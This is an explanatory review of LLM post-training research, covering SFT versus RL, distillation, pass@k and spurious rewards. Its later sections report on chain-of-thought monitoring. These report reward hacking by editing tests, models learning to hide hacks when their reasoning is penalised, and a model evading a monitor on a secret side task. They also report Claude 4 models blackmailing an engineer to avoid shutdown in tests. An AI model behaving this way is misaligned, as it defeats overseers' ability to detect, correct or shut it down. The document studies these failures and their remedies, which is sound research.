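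Some of what Hou's paper calls generalisation may be a matter of answer format. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gets about 10% right. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question, the model scored 1.1%, which is so far below chance that it probably didn't put its answer where the scoring program looked for it. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap in benchmark average between that model and the RL model.

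### Whose answers the model copies

In Hou's best SFT runs, most of the training data consisted of answers from a model that had already been through RL, and those answers wouldn't have existed without the RL run. R1's third stage raised the same difficulty because it also used SFT on answers from an RL-trained model.

"SFT or RL" therefore runs together two separate choices. One is who writes the answers that the model trains on. The other is how much each answer counts. Leaving out refinements such as GRPO's limits on each update, all of these methods adjust the model in the direction

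w ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the change to the weights that most quickly raises the probability of answer y to question x. The number w sets how far the weights move, and a negative w makes the answer less likely.

| Method | Who writes the answers | w |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on outside examples | People or another model | 1 for every answer |
| Rejection sampling | An earlier copy of the model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
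| GRPO | The model itself | Positive if right, negative if wrong |

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of methods that fall between these rows. Some use SFT for the questions a model always fails and RL for the rest. Another has the model imitate the first part of an expert's solution, then applies RL to the part the model writes itself.

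SFT can match RL when its examples include enough answers from a model that RL has already trained, at least for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics. It can also beat RL on a weak model if a stronger one supplies the worked solutions. Ren and colleagues found SFT ahead of GRPO on five reasoning benchmarks even for a 14-billion-parameter model, but a 32-billion-parameter model had written the SFT examples, and the two runs didn't use the same amount of computation. They warn against reading this result as a general advantage for SFT.

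None of this shows that SFT could have produced the same reasoning if no model had first learned from scores on its own attempts. Testing that would require thousands of long, careful solutions written by people. The closest evidence comes from Ren's experiment, where training on human-written solutions made the model worse. But many of those solutions were short and skipped steps, so it wasn't a fair test.

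Open models have this problem too. Olmo 3, a fully open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, was trained with SFT, DPO and then RLVR. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, says its SFT data came largely from Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models. Anyone can rerun Olmo 3's recipe without the RL stage, but the SFT data would still reflect whatever RL Alibaba and DeepSeek had used on the models that generated it.

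### How labs now combine the two

By 2026, some labs had stopped treating SFT and RL as alternatives. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, reviewed the recipes that companies had published up to June. Finbarr Timbers had worked with Lambert on Olmo 3. They found several companies adopting a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which works as follows:

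1. The lab trains a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, programming or web search. Each one goes through SFT and then RL.
2. A general model, the student, writes its own answers to questions from all of these areas. This is the "on-policy" part.
3. The lab passes each answer to the specialist in that area, the teacher, which gives its own probabilities for every token the student might have written at each point.
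4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The measure of how far apart they are is the reverse KL divergence. At each point in the answer it equals

Σ π(v) log [π(v) / π_T(v)]

where π(v) is the student's probability for token v, π_T(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the student has written "17 × 4 =" and gives 68 a probability of 70% and 58 a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.99) + 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.01), or about 0.78. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 30% on the wrong number. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the divergence would be zero.

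This method combines parts of RL and SFT. The student learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, as in RL, but gets guidance on every token, as in SFT. RLVR usually gives one score for the whole answer. The method still depends on RL because the teachers' skill comes partly from it, but most of the RL now happens when these specialists are trained.

Lambert and Timbers trace the method to MiMo Flash v2, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released around the start of 2026 with about six teachers. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the method's spread. RL has become expensive, and using it to train one model on mathematics, programming and computer use together eventually makes the model better at some and worse at others. Separate specialists are cheap to make, and different teams can work on them in parallel.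 Researchers have also learned more about how to do on-policy distillation well.

Multi-teacher distillation also works with ordinary SFT. DeepSeek V3.2, from December 2025, was trained with SFT on answers from six specialist models, then went through one more round of RL. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was trained in much the same way, with three specialists. Kimi K2.5 went through SFT and then RL, and its developers don't mention multi-teacher distillation. GLM-5 went through SFT and three stages of RL, and its developers used on-policy distillation from copies saved at earlier stages.

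Nvidia had a problem much like the one in Hou's experiment, where a model learned more from the answers of a closely related model than from those of a stronger one. Nvidia had developed the teacher and student models in parallel, using different SFT data. The student's answers therefore differed from those the teachers had been trained on, and Nvidia believes this made the teachers' guidance less reliable.

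The survey can cover only companies that publish their recipes, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their current models this way. Timbers thinks that some changes in the published recipes, such as the move away from training on human preferences, may reflect fashion more than careful comparisons. He also said it wasn't clear to him how much better on-policy distillation is than plain SFT on the teachers' answers. The closest evidence Lambert could offer was a table in Nvidia's report, and he couldn't fully work out what it compared.

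## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Even when a general model learns from RL-trained specialists, it isn't clear what RL did for the specialists. It may have taught them to solve problems the base model couldn't, or made them choose more reliably among solutions the base model could already write. Since April 2025, outsiders have argued about this mainly through experiments on small open models, most from Alibaba's Qwen family.

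### Many attempts at one problem

Accuracy on a single attempt can't settle the question, because a model that solves a problem once in twenty tries usually looks the same as one that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 5%, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%.

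A model can lead on this measure with one attempt and trail with many. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. RL then raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. These are the averages over both problems:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

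The RL version is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared RL-trained versions of several Qwen models and one Llama model with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The RL versions were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

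They concluded that RL makes a base model's right answers more frequent without adding new ones. The base model could solve almost every problem that its RL version could. It also gave high probability to the RL version's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed, so copying a stronger model seems to add solutions that a model doesn't find by itself.

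With many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes on one benchmark and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of software tests. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more RL would change the result.

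### Longer and broader training

Nvidia tried much more RL in a project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the extra training steps could expand what a model can reason about, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes fell. Nvidia's next method, BroRL, increases the number of answers the model writes to each question.

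*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another Nvidia report, describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The team trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Like DeepSeek, the team replaced the model's reference copy from time to time, usually when progress stalled or scores fell. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles, but such gains would also be expected under Yue's account.

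*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested the ProRL model at larger k on 1,060 competition problems. With one attempt per problem, the model beat its starting model by 11.4 points, but with 128 attempts it was 2.1 points behind. So prolonged RL didn't prevent the crossover in mathematics. Yang didn't test logic puzzles, where Nvidia's gains were largest.

Yang's results also weaken the original evidence. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss on the same 1,060 problems. Yang also retested four of the pairs that Yue's group used. The curves crossed in all four, but only one crossing had statistical support, and that support disappeared after correcting for the number of tests. The other crossings may still reflect real losses, because tests of this size often miss small ones. For one version of the ProRL comparison, Yang estimated that 1,000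 problems gave only a 21% chance of detecting the loss and that a reliable test would take 8,000.

The limit on answer length also affects whether the curves cross. Yang compared another RL-trained model, DeepScaleR, with its starting model. The curves didn't cross with a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed clearly at 32,000. Unfinished answers counted as wrong, and the 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the starting model's answers, compared with 12% of DeepScaleR's.

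Before ProRL, the model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. RL helped with hard problems on average, but the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems where the model kept repeating one wrong answer.

Yang also trained copies of a small Qwen model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts, including one that generated 4 answers per question during training and one that generated 16. A copy trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

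A model's pass@k can fall even when RL enables it to solve new problems, because it may also lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL and tracked the problems it had failed on all 256 attempts before RL. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that it could solve before.

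Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't meaningfully raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, making its wrong answers less likely, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the base model's.

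This is good evidence that RL can extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts. But 256 failures don't show that the model had no chance, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the strict view that, without outside help, RL can only change how often a model produces what it could already produce. In one sense that is nearly always true, since a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. But suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will finish 37% of the time. RL hasn't taught it any new step, but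 most users would say it had gained an ability. Experiments on short competition problems can't show much about this kind of gain.

### Random and wrong rewards

If RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has, it may not need accurate scores. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replacing the usual check of the final answer with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

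| What earned a point in training | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Scoring answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from scoring them correctly. Giving each answer a point with a probability anywhere from 0.1% to 70% led to similar final gains, although some runs took longer. With a probability of zero, every answer got the same score and the model learned nothing.

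Random and wrong rewards mostly failed on models from other families. With them, Llama models and OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, improved little or got worse, and OLMo 2 made large gains only with correct rewards. Qwen also benefited less on a newer exam. Random rewards raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer than the model's training data, the substitutes for correct rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

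### Why random rewards might work

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Training with random scores raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" improved its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of a Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

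This explains why writing more code would help Qwen, but not why random rewards would make it write more code. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so random rewards should push the model in no particular direction. The researchers suggest that the direction comes from clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, an update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. This may favour whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved reliably and instead rose or fell by chance from run to run.

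The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work. By February 2026, their revised abstract gave clipping as the explanation, although others had disputed it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything useful. They found that clipping makes answers more uniform, which doesn't reliably make them better. They also reported gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ, and concluded that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. But QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so Llama is their only example from another developer.

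Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems.

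Wu's group then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The group concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea by looking for the change inside Qwen's layers.

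The evidence of leaked questions is hard to dismiss, and it fits the weaker gains on the 2025 AIME. But Wu's experiment used long sums, which differ from competition problems in more ways than being new, so it doesn't rule out the code explanation. Shao's group also found that Qwen stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it couldn't have done just by recalling answers. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat template lowered the model's score before RL, so some of the later gain may have come from recovering from an awkward prompt format.

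By late 2026, researchers still hadn't agreed on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that bad rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo 2 changed by different amounts after training on identical answers with identical random scores. Giving a model meaningless strings of tokens also led to very different results with and without a mathematics instruction. The starting model and the prompt can evidently affect the result even when the score carries no information.

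### A literature built on one model family

Qwen models are free to download and good at mathematics, so they became the usual choice for academic experiments on RL. If almost any reward improves Qwen's score on an old benchmark, an improvement is weak evidence that a new method works. Shao's group retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and one that trains it on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models and mostly failed on others. A sound test would need a comparison run with random rewards, a second model family and questions written after the models' training data was collected.

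The same caution applies to other evidence about RL. Most of the recent comparisons with SFT used Qwen models, as did DeepSeek's experiment showing that RL could improve a model released before o1. DeepSeek tested that model on the 2024 AIME. Wu's group found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem's text, could fill in the rest for a fifth of that exam's problems. They didn't test the older Qwen model that DeepSeek used, so its improvement may still have been genuine.

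Leaked questions could also have made Yue's base models look better with many attempts, because a memorised answer counts as a solution. But leaks probably don't explain the 9-point lead on Minerva. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen base models that Wu tested could complete fewer than 1% of Minerva problems when given the first 60% of the text.

### What Ord reads from the labs' charts

None of these experiments used nearly as much RL as frontier labs can afford. Outsiders have had to estimate how RL scales at those labs from the few charts the labs publish. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, started with OpenAI's two-panel chart of o1's AIME scores. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that each covered roughly a hundredfold increase in computation.

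| Where the computation goes | Effect of 100 times more | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| RL training | From about 33% to 66% | About 10,000 times |
| Reasoning while answering | From about 20% to 80% | About 100 times |

A later OpenAI chart, which included o3, seemed to fit. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL computation grew 10,000 times.

Ord also separated two benefits of RL. An RL-trained model does somewhat better than its base model with answers of the same length, and it can make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer in his example. He attributed most of the improvement to the longer answers. If he is right, the company running the model has to pay for most of the benefit each time someone uses it.

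RL was still good value at first because labs used so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, using ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. In October 2025, Ord expected other labs to have perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL left.

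This is a reasonable use of the evidence, but the charts don't support very precise conclusions. They cover one exam and one company's methods, and a better algorithm could change the slope. Ord also had to assume that OpenAI controlled how long o1 reasoned. Lambert guessed that it didn't. If he was right, the curve doesn't show how much a model gains from being made to reason for longer.

### How much information a reward contains

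In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord gave a more theoretical reason to expect trouble. He estimated that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from RL than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can already predict most of the text, so Ord put the new information at about 3 bits per token.

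A right-or-wrong score gives at most one bit for the whole answer. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score gives on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.54 when p is 1 in 8. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, one bit works out at 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about three million.

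Ord suggested that RL can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, but won't bring the broad, unplanned improvements that came with larger pretraining runs. He acknowledged that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Scores for partial success would contain more information, and much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a comment, is of little use.

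A low information rate also doesn't by itself imply small gains. One bit can tell a model whether to write code or plain prose, and that choice made a 15-point difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. Shao's coin tosses contained no information about the right answers. A large gain on a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

Labs can also turn extra computation used in answering into training data by keeping the answers that pass a check, as DeepSeek did in R1's third stage. If the next model then needs less reasoning to get the same result, the lab runs the long reasoning once, to produce the training data, instead of with every use. The majority-vote reward in Shao's experiment also turned such computation into a training signal, using the model's own 64 attempts. Its success is hard to interpret, however, because rewards assigned by coin toss worked nearly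 as well on the same model.

This objection weakens Ord's argument about cost more than his argument about information. If a model writes eight answers and a program identifies the only correct one, that selection gives the model at most three bits of information, however long the answer is. Another model trained on that answer can learn from every token. Distillation can therefore pass a skill to other models efficiently once RL has found it, but finding it may still be slow.

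AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, but it's unclear how much RL contributed to these successes. The 2026 systems also had newer base models and more time to reason, and some used many agents and a program that checks proofs. With a reliable checker, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Its success then depends on pass@k at a very large k, where Yue's group found base models ahead. To measure RL's contribution, researchers would have to run the same system, with the same number of attempts, on a model trained without RL.

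## What is known about how labs train reasoning and character

The disputes over reinforcement learning so far have mostly been about how capable it makes a model. Labs also make training choices that affect whether people can trust a model, such as whether training acts on the model's chain of thought and how to shape the model's character. Outsiders find these choices even harder to check.

### Why labs try not to penalise a chain of thought

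A chain of thought is useful for safety because a person or another model can read it. If a model writes "I can't fix this bug, so I'll change the test instead", a monitor can catch the cheating before anyone uses the code. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without doing the task. They call a model monitorable if an observer can detect such behaviour, for example from its reasoning.

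A developer who reads that sentence may want to penalise the model for writing it. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, honest work passes 40% of the time, and changing the tests always works. The developer then subtracts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions changing the tests.

| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
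| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating still earns the most. RL can only reinforce behaviour the model produces, so the penalty might work if the model never cheated silently, but once it does so occasionally, training reinforces silent cheating.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led models to hide their intent. In the same year, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

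### The dispute over o3

The reasoning of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, was strange and sometimes hard to read. In a 2026 online discussion, one critic of OpenAI took this as a sign that the company had trained heavily against o3's chain of thought.

Another participant thought this was implausible. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it said that it couldn't train a chain of thought to follow its policies if it wanted to use it for monitoring. In December 2024 it said again that it avoided direct pressure on the chain of thought during RL, though by then o3's training was over. The participant also cited a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, who had seen o3's reasoning at various stages of training. That researcher thought the most likely cause was an SFT stage in deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules.

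The Apollo researcher's evidence is better. Several training histories could produce the same odd text in a finished model, but someone who sees the reasoning at different stages of training can tell roughly when it became odd. The evidence is still a second-hand report of a judgement about the most likely cause, and the public can't inspect the reasoning traces.

Reasoning can also read oddly without concealing anything. The participant pointed to a study of this. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that o3 was about as easy to monitor as o4-mini and easier than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning reads much more cleanly. So there is little reason to believe that OpenAI trained against o3's reasoning. But there may still be a problem even if SFT is the explanation. Another participant objected that labs fine-tune on chains of thought without showing that models stay as monitorable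 in harder cases.

OpenAI's statements are also weaker evidence than they look, because a lab can break its own rule without noticing. Three labs disclosed in 2026 that they had done this.

### Accidental training on reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the clearest numbers. It describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) drew attention to this passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

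Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have thought hacking was declining. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. But this is one small pair of runs, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

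Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers. A technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. These episodes were all in computer use, office work and a few science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

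Anthropic doesn't know how much this error changed Mythos's reasoning. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the chain of thought was long, Mythos succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models, but a more capable model might have improved even without the error. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* mentions another worrying result, in which Mythos continued an attempt to compromise research and its reasoning matched its actions less well than Opus's or Sonnet's did. If the comparison was with the 4.6 versions, exposure to the error can't be the whole explanation, because those models were exposed to it too.

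*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an outside review, lists two further incidents. Claude Opus 4's training had exposed its reasoning to the reward calculation, apparently because Anthropic hadn't settled whether to avoid this, and a separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes near the end of training. The review suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward calculation. At that error's 8% rate, the chance of finding at least one faulty input would have been 99.98%, compared with under 1% for the smaller error.

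Anthropic's report acknowledges that the exposed reasoning reached preference models in some cases. One reader doubted that the exposure mattered, because a program checking an office task doesn't assess the model's reasoning. The report supports the reply to this doubt, which was that a model doing the scoring might well give a lower score for a stated intention to cheat.

The same review praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, partly because the reviewers had "heard" that staff were working hard on it. OpenAI later built a system to detect the problem and found that models that score answers had received the reasoning during some past RL training, including in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Staff may have been working hard on the problem and still not have prevented every case.

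OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to outsiders before publication, which led to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI argued that the damage was probably minimal because letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and because a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but didn't rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

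Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the scoring model penalizes only those attempts. The penalty falls on 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Neither of OpenAI's tests would detect this, but over a long enough run the model might still learn to stop mentioning these goals. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

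Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on how much RL there was. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalty would have covered about 150 million of them. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive. Its staff also told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. OpenAI ran experiments that put more samples under this kind of pressure, and the reasoning changed little. However, those experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare admissions might respond differently.

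### Indirect pressure on reasoning

A lab can fix these errors and still end up with less informative reasoning, because a new model can learn old habits from earlier models' transcripts. Mythos's early training included SFT on transcripts from older Claude models, which had themselves been trained on transcripts from still older ones. According to Anthropic, this chain goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

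Another possible route is spillover. Training scores the final answer, and a model that doesn't distinguish sharply between its answer and its reasoning may start to make both look good. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that this matters more in Claude than the accidents do. If he is right, a lab's promise not to score the chain of thought is useful but doesn't guarantee much.

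Outsiders can still measure some of the results. The CoTControl benchmark tests how well a model can control the content of its reasoning. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any newer model, but that nobody had known this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The test shows that the model has the ability, but not which part of Google's training produced it.

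### A study only a lab could run

To find the causes, researchers need to compare models whose training they know. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues did this in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning looks like.

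For pretraining, they used perplexity, which is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average loss per token. The losses that DeepMind's formula predicts for Gopher and Chinchilla, 1.97 and 1.92, correspond to perplexities of about 7.2 and 6.8. This means each model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Wang and colleagues found that base models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also help. RL and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their reasoning. Neither ability is the same as hiding misbehaviour, and the researchers call both imperfect proxies. But they expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. If so, even a lab that never penalises a chain of thought will lose some ability to monitor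 its models, because better pretraining reduces their need to write their reasoning down.

An outsider could run parts of this study on small open models, but not on a series of frontier base models with known losses. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asked every frontier lab to publish the relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released perplexity figures.

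*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Press reports based on a leak describe Astra as a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. That would fit Wang's finding about architecture, but outsiders can't tell how much of the decline in incriminating information is due to the design.

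They can test possible remedies on models they are able to retrain. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. The method improved monitorability in three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. This suggests that a ban on all training that involves the chain of thought may be too broad, although nobody has shown that the method works in a frontier model.

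### What Anthropic disclosed about character training

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these describe the goal of character training, not the method. In May 2026, Greenblatt complained that the public had very little confirmed information about why frontier models seem to behave well, or which parts of training are responsible. He thought people could get a reasonable idea from rumours and private conversations. However, this is only possible for people who hear them.

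Just after he posted this, Anthropic published much of what he had asked for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The team considered three explanations for the model's misbehaviour in tests. The safety training might have encouraged it by mistake, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They settled on the gap, since nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario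 was not named Claude, which supports this explanation.

They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Examples added | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
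| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right behaviour helped only a little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. In the last set of examples, the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set worked as well as adding the reasons, with a small fraction of the data, even though it didn't resemble the tests at all. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

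In separate experiments, they trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on the documents also lasted through later RL.

These comparisons are much better evidence than staff remarks about character. The team also reported that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. An outsider who relied on the blackmail test would have thought Anthropic had solved the problem in Sonnet 4.5.

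The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. The team ruled out a side effect of other training as the cause partly because behaviour kept improving during RL. But that RL used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show much about whether training on programming or mathematics made behaviour worse.

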